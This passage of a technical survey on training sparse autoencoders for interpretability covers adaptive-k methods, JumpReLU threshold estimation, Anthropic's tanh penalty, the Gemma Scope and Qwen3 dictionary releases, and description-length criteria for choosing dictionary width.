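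On Pythia-160M, a small pool of candidates made it easier to detect known concepts from a few latents and reduced absorption, but made reconstruction somewhat worse. The results were less encouraging on a synthetic dataset that Oozeer and colleagues built with rare, strong features alongside common, weak ones to reproduce the lottery. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, and their own method did much worse, which they attribute to unstable training. High explained variance doesn't prove that BatchTopK recovered the weak features, but the test provides no evidence that it lost them.

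### Predicting k for each input

Other designs estimate how many latents an input needs before choosing them. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) base the number on the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density, and fitted a linear function that predicts the rating from the activation vector. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The SAE converts the predicted rating into a k between 20 and 320 and otherwise works like TopK.

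Yao and colleagues report that their SAE has lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds at equal sparsity, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But they trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 passages, about 15 activation vectors per latent, so the ranking may not hold with the more usual hundreds of millions of tokens. They also added back a small L1 penalty. It also isn't obvious that a passage that a language model rates as difficult has more features present at its last token.

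SoftSAE learns the number of active latents from the reconstruction task, without ratings. A small network takes the activation vector and predicts a value of k, up to twice the target average. Training begins with a soft selection, because a hard one would give this network no gradient. In the soft version, every latent gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted k. A penalty discourages the average prediction from exceeding the target. Soft selection lets the SAE store information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights, so Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network near the end of training and finish with ordinary hard selection.

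The predictions look sensible on images: a bird against a plain background gets few latents, and a cluttered scene or one containing text gets many. The measured benefit on Gemma-2-2B is lower absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction:

| Target k | Explained variance: TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Absorption: TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 |
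| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 |

From k = 40 upward, SoftSAE has the lowest absorption of the three. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width, had even lower absorption at every k except 320, including 0.015 at k = 80. It is unclear whether the varying budget causes SoftSAE's improvement, because SoftSAE also differs from TopK in its soft training phase. Training SoftSAE on Gemma took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other methods, and the soft selection becomes a bottleneck as dictionaries get wider.

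## JumpReLU: penalising the number of active latents

After training, a BatchTopK encoder applies the same threshold to every latent. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a separate threshold for each latent, and its training penalises L0 itself. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Jumping Ahead*. If s is a latent's pre-activation and θ its threshold, which is always positive, the latent's value is

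z = s if s > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

The activation function is older than JumpReLU SAEs. A 2015 paper on autoencoders used it, and a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks named it JumpReLU. A Gated SAE with shared weights also computes the same function, so the new part of JumpReLU SAEs was the training method.

Rescaling cannot lower an L0 penalty, because halving every activation and doubling every direction leaves the number of active latents unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fixed the directions at length 1, but later found that dropping this constraint made no difference to the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction.

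### Hard thresholding

Consider again a single latent and an activation vector of size x along its direction. If the latent fires, the penalty is λ whatever its value, so the best value is z = x and the total loss is λ. If it stays silent, the loss is x². Firing is worth its cost only if x² exceeds λ, so the ideal rule is

z = x if x > √λ, and z = 0 otherwise.

This rule is hard thresholding. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.45.

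| True size x | Value under L1 (λ = 0.2) | Value under L0 (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5 |

The L0 penalty does not shrink values above its threshold. At the λ used here, it sets values below about 0.45 to zero, while L1 does so only below 0.1. Raising the L1 cutoff to 0.45 would take a λ of about 0.89, which would shrink a true value of 1 to 0.55.

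*AbsTopK* (2025) derives both rules by finding the value that minimises the penalty plus half the squared distance from the pre-activation. Because of the factor of one half, its threshold for the L0 penalty is √(2λ).

Hard thresholding lacks two convenient properties of L1. As x passes the threshold, the latent's value jumps from 0 to 0.45, whereas under L1 it rises gradually from zero. The loss is also no longer convex. When x = 0.4, the loss is 0.16 at z = 0 and 0.2 at z = 0.4, but any small change from z = 0.4 increases the loss, so a gradient-based search over z could get stuck there.

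### A gradient for the threshold

In a real dictionary, latents overlap, and training has to find each latent's threshold θ, which ordinary gradients can't do. Suppose θ is 0.40 and a latent's pre-activation on some input is 0.8. Raising θ to 0.41 changes neither the latent's value nor L0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is zero. The same is true for every input except one whose pre-activation is exactly θ, where the loss jumps.

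The key observation of Rajamanoharan and colleagues is that the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly with θ. Raising θ from 0.40 to 0.41 silences the latent on the inputs whose pre-activations lie between those values. For an isolated latent with λ = 0.2, each of these inputs gains about 0.16 in error and saves 0.2 in penalty, so θ should rise. Starting from 0.50, the same step would add about 0.25 in error to save 0.2, so θ should fall. In general, the slope of the expected loss is

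(G(θ) − λ) p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at θ, and G(θ) is the average reduction in squared error when the latent fires on inputs whose pre-activation is exactly θ. For an isolated latent, G(θ) = θ², so the slope is zero at θ = √λ, as before.

The formula also shows why latents might need different thresholds. Let r be the part of the activation vector that the other active latents leave unexplained, and d the latent's direction, with length 1. Firing with value θ reduces the squared error by

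‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ(d·r) − θ²

If the latent's feature is present with value θ, then d·r = θ and firing reduces the error by θ². If the reading is only interference from features that other latents already account for, then d·r = 0 and firing increases the error by θ². Suppose one in four readings near the threshold is interference. Then G(θ) is ¾θ² − ¼θ², or ½θ², and the threshold settles at √(2λ), about 0.63. A latent with more interference needs a higher threshold, which BatchTopK cannot provide because it uses a single threshold for all latents.

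Almost no input has a pre-activation of exactly θ, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from inputs that fall in a narrow window around it. The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. The encoder computes its outputs with the real step, but for the gradient calculation the training code substitutes these pseudo-derivatives:

- for the latent's value z, with respect to θ: −θ/ε if s is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise
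- for the latent's contribution to L0, with respect to θ: −1/ε if s is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

The true derivatives are infinitely narrow spikes at s = θ, and the substitutes spread each spike evenly over the window. A method that uses a step to compute outputs and a substitute slope to compute gradients is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify the substitute slopes by proving that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch estimates the slope of the expected loss through kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method based on nearby samples. Triangular and Gaussian windows worked about as well as the rectangular one.

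The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and decoder directions are trained on the reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK SAE.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Narrowing the window reduces the bias of the estimate but makes it noisier. For an isolated latent with θ = 0.4, λ = 0.2 and an even pre-activation density of 0.2 near the threshold, the true slope is (0.16 − 0.2) × 0.2, or −0.008. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, about 20 fall within a window of width 0.1, and the estimate averages −0.010, close to the true slope. With a window of width 0.001, about four batches out of five have no inputs in the window. When one input falls within it, the estimate is about 0.12 or −0.2, depending on which side of the threshold the input is on. The average over many batches is right, but a single batch is a poor guide to which way to move θ.

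Widening the window to 0.4 reduces the noise, but the threshold then settles at 0.50 instead of 0.45 because the estimate includes inputs too far from θ. As a result, the latent stays inactive on some inputs where activating it would lower the total loss.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that a large bandwidth gives SAEs that are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could, and that with a small bandwidth the thresholds fail to train and the SAEs don't become sparse. They chose a bandwidth of 0.001 after tests at several layers and sites, with activation vectors scaled to an average squared length of 1.

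That number means little without the scaling. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) set both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 1.0 for its synthetic data. *Jumping Ahead*'s lead author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, has written that a single bandwidth can be too wide for some latents in a dictionary, and that fixing this would require a reliable way to adapt the bandwidth during training.

### Aiming for a particular L0

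A plain L0 penalty brings back the search for a suitable λ, which Bussmann and colleagues consider a major drawback compared with TopK and BatchTopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a way round it. Since the estimator can supply a threshold gradient for any function of L0, they replace the penalty with

λ(L0/L0* − 1)²

where L0* is the target. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the original penalty.

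Applying the penalty to each input separately, as in the paper's formula, would bring back some of TopK's pressure to use the same number of latents on every input. With a target of 20, for example, two inputs that use 10 and 30 latents both incur a penalty, even though their average is on target. Applying the penalty to the average L0 of a batch avoids this problem.

### What the first comparison found

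Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at nine sites in Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently preserved the model's text predictions better than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. It also took less compute to train than either, since it needs no sorting and no auxiliary loss.

JumpReLU latents were about as interpretable as those of the other two kinds of SAE. Five people rated 405 latents and gave similar scores to all three kinds. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated, but the test was lenient because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had seen when writing the explanations. Even an untrained SAE scored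 clearly above zero.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. The L0 penalty may encourage them, because on each token it penalises a strong activation no more than a weak one. At λ = 0.2, an activation of 5 adds 1 to the loss under L1 but 0.2 under L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these latents might also remove JumpReLU's advantage, since Gated SAEs could already be close to the best reconstruction possible without them.

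### Anthropic's tanh penalty

The January 2025 method with which Anthropic replaced L1 keeps the learned thresholds and the straight-through estimator, but uses a smooth approximation to L0:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[tanh(4z₁‖d₁‖) + … + tanh(4zₘ‖dₘ‖)]

It also adds a small penalty on inactive latents to reduce the number of dead ones. In a February 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, Adam Jermyn and colleagues had proposed a tanh penalty to address a problem with L1.

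For a decoder direction of length 1, tanh(4z) is 0.20 at z = 0.05, 0.66 at z = 0.2, 0.96 at z = 0.5 and 0.999 at z = 1. The sum therefore counts the active latents, except for very weak ones. Unlike L0, it has to be weighted by decoder length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

The scale of the data makes the approximation even closer. Anthropic rescales its inputs to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so the average length is 48 in a model with 2,304 dimensions. The recommended λ is between 10 and 20. At those values, an isolated latent with a direction of length 1 lowers the total loss by firing only if its activation is above about 3.2 to 4.5. The tanh curve is almost perfectly flat at such activations, so the ideal rule for when to fire is nearly the same as under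 L0.

The two methods differ more in how training proceeds. An exact L0 penalty gives the encoder weights no gradient, but tanh has a slope at small values, so a tanh penalty can push weak activations down directly. Anthropic also lets gradients from the estimator reach all the SAE's parameters. The estimator's bandwidth is 2, about 1/24 of the average vector length in the 2,304-dimensional example, compared with about 1/1,000 in *Gemma Scope*. Far more inputs should therefore contribute to each threshold's gradient. Anthropic raises λ gradually from zero throughout training, whereas *Gemma Scope* raises it over the first 10,000 steps.

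Anthropic had not tested most of these choices separately. The most direct evidence that they help comes from a 2025 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. It reports that the original method was very hard to use because L0 hardly responded to λ for the first billion tokens or so, successful training took about 2 billion, and the method never worked on a toy model. Anthropic's version responded to λ, needed fewer tokens and worked on toy models. Its L0 on toy models tends to settle near the true L0, which *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also reports.

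This is one researcher's experience, not a controlled comparison. It is consistent with the good results in *Jumping Ahead*, where every SAE trained for 8 billion tokens, long enough to get past a slow start. It also helps explain why many researchers with smaller budgets preferred BatchTopK.

### Gemma Scope and the Qwen3 dictionaries

JumpReLU has been used most visibly in large public collections of SAEs such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents. Training used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and, in total, over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

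Lieberum and colleagues say they chose JumpReLU because it gives slightly better reconstruction at a given L0 and lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The evidence for better reconstruction is the comparison in *Jumping Ahead*, which largely the same team ran on one of the same models. BatchTopK, which came out later, also lets the number of active latents vary.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To train it, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept JumpReLU and the bandwidth of 0.001 but replaced the plain L0 penalty with a quadratic penalty around a target L0, using targets from 10 to 150.

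McDougall and colleagues also had a new reason for staying with JumpReLU, because it let them penalise latents that fire too often. A latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for the frequency too. An aggressive setting of the penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, which deals with the fault that *Jumping Ahead* had reported. The release also uses Matryoshka training, so its quality can't be attributed to JumpReLU alone.

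In 2026, researchers at Alibaba described a set of JumpReLU SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and promised to release the weights later. The set covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and the first nine layers of the 8B model, with target L0s of 80 and 160. On the 1.7B model, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance, but the model's predictions were generally closer to the originals when reconstructions replaced its activations.

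The Alibaba researchers give the same reasons for using JumpReLU as Lieberum and colleagues, and cite Gemma Scope's results instead of running their own comparison. *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team's TopK collection, also covers Qwen3 models, but in their base versions, before instruction tuning. The two collections differ in both training data and activation rule, so comparing them would not show which rule is better.

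## Description length: counting the bits of an explanation

An L0 penalty adds the same amount for every active latent, regardless of how rarely that latent fires or how many others the encoder could have chosen. Description length instead counts the bits needed to specify which latents are active, their values and, in principle, the dictionary itself.

The usual picture is of a sender and a receiver. The sender has a set of activation vectors, and the receiver has to rebuild each one to within an agreed error, the tolerance. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latent values for each vector, and the receiver computes the weighted sums. So

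description length = bits for all the latent values + bits for the decoder

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the model with the smallest total description length, on the grounds that a model can shorten the description only by capturing some regularity in the data.

The principle is older than SAEs. Zemel and Hinton (1993), in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, divided an autoencoder's message into the code for each input, the weights that turn codes back into inputs, and corrections for any remaining error. They trained networks to minimise the total length of the codes and corrections, and did not count the weights.

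Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* gives an example with small images of curves. A network with 24 hidden units, only one of them active at a time, needed 4 bits per image for the code and 36 for the corrections. Dividing the units into four groups, with one active unit in each, lengthened the code to 7 bits but cut the corrections to 18, so the total fell from 40 bits to 25 even though more units were active.

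*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) derives code lengths for sparse dictionaries of image patches. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the MDL principle to SAEs.

### What an active latent costs

Naming one of 8 latents takes 3 bits, because three binary digits have 8 combinations. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits. If each value takes another B bits, a list of the active latents and their values costs

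L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this formula to an open-source SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per value, which is an 8-bit number without its sign, since these latents are never negative. Naming a latent takes 14.6 bits, so the cost is 65 × 21.6, or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376. (Raw activations can be negative, so with a sign bit the figure should be 6,144.)

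In this formula, doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit to the index of every active latent. At an L0 of 65, doubling therefore shortens the description only if L0 falls to 62 or below at the same error.

The formula is an upper bound because it encodes the active latents as an ordered list, and the receiver doesn't need the order. Ramírez and Sapiro instead send the number of active entries, then an index that picks out one of the possible sets of that size. For the GPT-2 SAE, their method would name the active latents in about 662 bits instead of 950, reducing the total to 1,117 bits. Naming the latents would still take more bits than giving their values, as it did for the image patches that Ramírez and Sapiro coded.

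Both methods treat all latents as equally likely to fire. An entropy code gives shorter messages to more common events, and Claude Shannon proved that the best length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits. The table leaves out the bits for the latent's value.

| Latent fires on | L0 it adds | Bits to report a firing | Bits to report silence | Average bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
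| 1 input in 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1 input in 10 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 input in 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 inputs in 10 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

L0 counts every firing equally, whereas the entropy code uses about 10 bits for each firing of a latent that fires once in 1,000 inputs and 3.3 bits for one that fires once in 10. A hundred of the rarer latents add as much to L0 as one of the more common ones, but recording which of them fired takes 1.14 bits per input instead of 0.47. The code also needs as few bits to record whether a latent fired when it is almost always on as when it is almost always off. However, at 7 bits each, the values of a latent that fires on 90% of inputs would add 6.3 bits per input.

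### What the dictionary costs

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their bit counts because the sender transmits it only once. Whether this is reasonable depends on the amount of data. The GPT-2 dictionary holds 25,000 × 768 numbers, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. That is 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens, but 1,536 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, which is more than the latent values need.

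Results from Ramírez and Sapiro are consistent with this. They count the dictionary's bits and remove entries as long as doing so shortens the total message. They started with 256 entries and kept 250 for patches from a whole database of photographs, then started with those 250 and kept 170 for a single photograph. A single photograph is also less varied, so the bits needed to describe the dictionary may not be the only reason they kept fewer entries.

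The decoder matters most at the sparse extreme, where every activation vector has its own latent and L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues set D to the number of possible sequences of 128 GPT-2 tokens, which makes log₂ D about 1,999. They report 13,993 bits per token, but they got this by multiplying 7 by 1,999. Their own formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than the SAE's 1,405 bits, but far fewer than the raw activations need.

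Even 2,006 is too high for any real dataset, because almost none of those sequences occur. A dataset of a billion tokens needs at most a billion latents, and identifying one takes 30 bits. The value can always be 1, so it takes no bits. If we counted only the bits that encode the latents, this useless dictionary would have a description more than 40 times shorter than the SAE's. But the decoder rules it out, because it needs 768 new numbers for every token, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. The decoder's bits are negligible only if the dictionary's width stays fixed as the data grows.

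### Squared error and penalty as a code length

The SAE objectives in the earlier sections add a penalty to a squared error, and this sum can also be read as a number of bits. Suppose the sender transmits corrections for the remaining error, as in the 1993 papers. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and the sender rounds them to steps of width t, Hinton and Zemel's formula gives the cost of an error r in one coordinate. In bits, it is

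log₂(1/t) + ½ log₂(2πσ²) + r²/(2σ² ln 2)

Only the last term depends on r. Adding up the coordinates, charging c bits for each active latent and multiplying everything by 2σ² ln 2 gives, apart from a constant,

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0, with λ = 2σ²c ln 2

This is the JumpReLU objective, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. In the GPT-2 example, each active latent takes 21.6 bits to describe, so λ is about 30σ². An isolated latent should fire when its value exceeds √λ, which is about 5.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

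TopK fits the same scheme. It fixes the number of active latents, and therefore the length of the list in bits, so training only has to reduce the corrections. L1 corresponds to an odd code in which each active latent adds bits only in proportion to its value. A value of 5 then adds 25 times as many bits as a value of 0.2, though both would take 7 bits in the GPT-2 example.

Rounding also removes a difficulty with the spike-and-slab prior, whose infinite spike makes zero the most probable value whatever the data. Suppose a latent fires with probability π and its values spread evenly over a range of length R. After rounding to steps of width t, any particular nonzero value has probability πt/R, and zero has probability 1 − π. Both are now ordinary probabilities, and the extra cost of firing is

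log₂((1 − π)/π) + log₂(R/t) bits

With 128 steps in the range, this comes to 17 bits for a latent that fires once in 1,000 inputs and 10.2 for one that fires once in 10. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) derives an L0 penalty of the same form for groups of latents. Its formula omits the step width t, which is equivalent to setting t to 1 in whatever units the activations use. That choice matters because the number of bits that firing adds grows without limit as t shrinks.

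### Choosing between dictionaries

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The researchers hoped this would settle both what a feature is and how many latents a dictionary should have. A wider dictionary takes more bits to send, but it usually makes the codes sparser, so they take fewer bits. The total number of bits may therefore have a minimum at some dictionary width.

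They tested the idea on synthetic data by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and learning dictionaries of various sizes. To measure information, they sorted the numbers in the codes and the dictionary into 100 bins and added up −log₂ p for every number, where p is the probability of its bin. Dictionaries with the true number of entries gave the best combinations of error and total information. They wrote that a similar minimum in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. They had no such result and expected to change the measure.

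Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for SAEs:

1. Choose a tolerance ε for the reconstruction error, or for the rise in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with various widths and sparsity levels that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, including zero, and add up the entropies.
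5. Select the SAE with the smallest total.

An SAE is ε-MDL-optimal if it has the shortest description of any SAE with a loss below ε. The search for one covers only SAEs that have been trained, so the best it finds may not be optimal.

One experiment measured description length on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using BatchTopK SAEs with a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding the nonzero values to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001. The narrowest and widest dictionaries gave the longest descriptions. Narrow dictionaries had a high L0 and used most of their bits for values, and their latents looked like small fragments of digits or dense patterns. Very wide dictionaries had a low L0 but used many bits to identify the active latents, many of which resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate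 width, made up of pen strokes that different digits could share.

This result is appealing because strokes are a natural way to describe handwriting. But the SAEs worked on images, not network activations, and the evidence for strokes comes from inspecting a sample of latents. The entropy calculation also leaves out the decoder, which is hard to justify for a dataset this small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 8 bits per number, storing each latent's direction takes about 0.1 bits per image. A thousand latents would add about 105 bits per image, and including these bits would move the minimum toward narrower dictionaries.

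A minimum can also be too shallow to settle the width. Ramírez and Sapiro learned dictionaries for one photograph in three ways, minimising the full code length each time:

| Method | Dictionary entries | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove entries from a large dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Add entries one at a time, retraining fully | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Add entries one at a time, retraining briefly | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

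The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its description is less than 2% shorter. Any of the three dictionaries would work for compression, but a difference this small is weak evidence about which entries are real.

### Independent additivity

The shortest description of some data need not be one that anybody can understand. A nonlinear decoder might compress activations further than a weighted sum does, but each latent's contribution could then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, independent additivity, under which the explanation of a set of latents is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

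e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here each zᵢ is the part of the code for one latent. For explanations in words, "sum" means something like putting the words together, as in "big", "blue" and "ball". Without this property, a reader would have to study combinations of latents, and 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs.

An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement for reconstruction because it adds one vector per latent. A decoder that arranges latents in trees, where a latent can fire only if its parent does, also meets it and can shorten the description of hierarchical concepts. But the layers that process the activation vector are nonlinear, so the effect of changing two latents together on the model's output can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

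The requirement that each latent make sense alone also determines how to count bits. The sender describes each latent separately, so the total is the sum of the individual entropies. This overcounts the bits when latents fire together. Two latents that are always active on the same tenth of the inputs take 0.94 bits to describe separately, although 0.47 bits would describe both.

### Two codes for one vector

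Error and L0 together may not determine which latents should explain a vector. Take a dictionary that includes three directions of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 1)

The vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. Both codes have zero error and an L0 of 2, so these usual criteria give no reason to prefer either. If d₂ and d₃ have different labels, the same vector has two different explanations. One argument that standard SAEs might be incoherent as a method of explanation is based on this ambiguity.

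Description length usually breaks the tie. If d₂ fires once in 1,000 inputs and d₃ once in 10, naming d₃ takes 6.6 fewer bits. The values matter too, because unusual values take more bits to encode than typical ones. But L1 also breaks the tie, and here the other code has the lower L1, 2 against 2.4. So the argument shows that L0 needs a supplement, but not that it has to be description length.

The solution is also somewhat circular, because a latent's frequency depends on how the encoder has resolved such ties before. An encoder that always picks d₃ makes d₃ common, so d₃ takes fewer bits to encode, which favors picking it again. The same would happen with d₂ if the encoder always picked that instead.

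A complete count of bits can allow more than one code for the same input. Hinton and Zemel point out that when two codes are equally long, the sender can shorten the description by one bit by choosing between them at random, because the choice can carry one bit of some other message. The receiver recovers that bit after rebuilding the inputs exactly and repeating the sender's training.

### Dependence on the code and the tolerance

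Counting bits requires choosing a code, and Zemel and Hinton showed how much the choice affects what a network learns. If the sender transmits each unit's activity separately, any information that two units share is sent twice, so training pushes the units toward statistical independence. In their network, 100 hidden units had positions on a two-dimensional map, and the sender transmitted the centre of a bump of activity on the map and corrections to the bump's shape. The network learned from images of a shape in varying positions. Units close together on the map came to respond to similar positions, so their activities were highly correlated. Minimising description length produced this redundancy because the code needed few bits to describe it.

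Description length can also be used to compare quite different kinds of dictionary. Fel and colleagues group directions into blocks that switch on and off together, so that a block can represent a curved surface or a circle. L0 is a poor basis for comparing these with ordinary SAEs, because an active block of four directions could count as one unit or four. Both can instead be measured in bits. Naming four separate latents out of 25,000 takes 58 bits, while naming one block out of 6,250 takes 12.6, though the block's values may need a few more bits for their signs.

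On real activations from the image model DINOv3, all three kinds of block dictionary that Fel and colleagues tested gave shorter descriptions than dictionaries of single directions. The concepts the block dictionaries recovered typically had two to four dimensions. This is some evidence that directions in the model come in small groups. However, the researchers trained the dictionaries to reconstruct activations and used description length only to compare them.

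A comparison of description lengths is fair only if both codes have the same error. The GPT-2 comparison is unfair because the SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the raw activations are almost exact. A standard result in rate–distortion theory implies that the best dense code needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per dimension to explain 93% of the variance. For 768 dimensions that is 1,473 bits, only slightly more than the SAE's 1,405, so most of the SAE's apparent saving came from its larger error. The SAE could still be the better explanation, because the dense code would not be independently additive.

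The researcher also chooses the tolerance, and changing it can change which dictionary is selected. If the tolerance is loose enough, the shortest description uses no latents, and the receiver uses the average activation vector every time. Ramírez and Sapiro could avoid choosing a tolerance because digital images have whole-number brightness levels, which the sender can reproduce exactly. Activations have no comparable natural precision, and reproducing every digit would use many bits to encode noise.

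Even with all these choices made, a short code can mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 as the cost of a message and leave out the decoder. They consider concepts with perpendicular directions of length 1 that are either present or absent. If every latent represents a single concept, then

average squared error + L0 = average number of concepts present

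so each firing removes exactly 1 from the error. But a latent that merges two concepts removes 2 when both are present. When L0 is limited, the best dictionary may therefore contain mixed latents, and a dictionary of pure ones has to accept a higher L0 or a larger error. In tests with 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, Mencattini and colleagues found this trade-off in trained TopK SAEs too.

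When two concepts always occur together, using one latent for both gives a lower L0 and a shorter description length than using two, so replacing L0 with description length doesn't prevent the merge. When the concepts sometimes occur apart, separate latents can give a shorter description length even if they don't give a lower L0, which is relevant to feature splitting.

### Training on description length

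Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training many SAEs to select one takes a lot of compute, and they leave adding an entropy term to the training loss for future work. The earlier methods trained on code length. Ramírez and Sapiro alternated between updating the codes and the dictionary. For each patch, they tried changing each entry's value, kept the one change that gave the shortest message, and repeated this until no change made the message shorter. This is practical for 250 entries, but much less so for 25,000 latents and billions of tokens.

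One way to train SAEs with an entropy term might be to use the straight-through gradient for a latent's firing frequency p, which Gemma Scope 2 already used. Ignoring the latent's values, the slope of its entropy with respect to p is log₂((1 − p)/p). The entropy term would therefore act like an L0 penalty with a separate λ for each latent, adding about 10 bits per firing at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and 3.2 at 1 in 10. Rare latents would get the largest penalty, which could push them toward never firing. The penalty would be negative for latents that fire more than half the time, so training would encourage them to fire even more, unless the bits for their values outweighed the reduction in entropy.

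Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, include a charge for the dictionary in the training objective, though not in bits. They minimise

total squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all latent values) + λ₂ × (sum of each latent's largest value)

where "largest" means the largest on any input in the dataset. A latent that takes the value 0.5 on a single input adds 0.5λ₁ + 0.5λ₂. If it takes that value on 1,000 inputs, it adds 500λ₁ but still only 0.5λ₂. The last term therefore behaves like the one-time cost of sending a direction, and it weighs most heavily on latents that are seldom used. Unlike a real storage cost, it also depends on how strongly the latent fires.

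Zhao and colleagues derive the objective from a probabilistic model and use the model to estimate λ₁ and λ₂ from the data. On patches of small photographs, their method used 19 of 128 available latents, while a JumpReLU SAE used 61. The root-mean-square errors were 0.099 for their method and 0.104 for the SAE. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the methods were about equally accurate. The new method took 44 seconds to train, compared with 3 for the SAE. Both learned from only 2,000 patches, which is a hard test for an SAE and far less data than the billions of activation vectors used for language models.

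## Feature splitting: one concept becomes several latents

The best-known case of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as text with letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary with 4,096, three together covered roughly the same tokens, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

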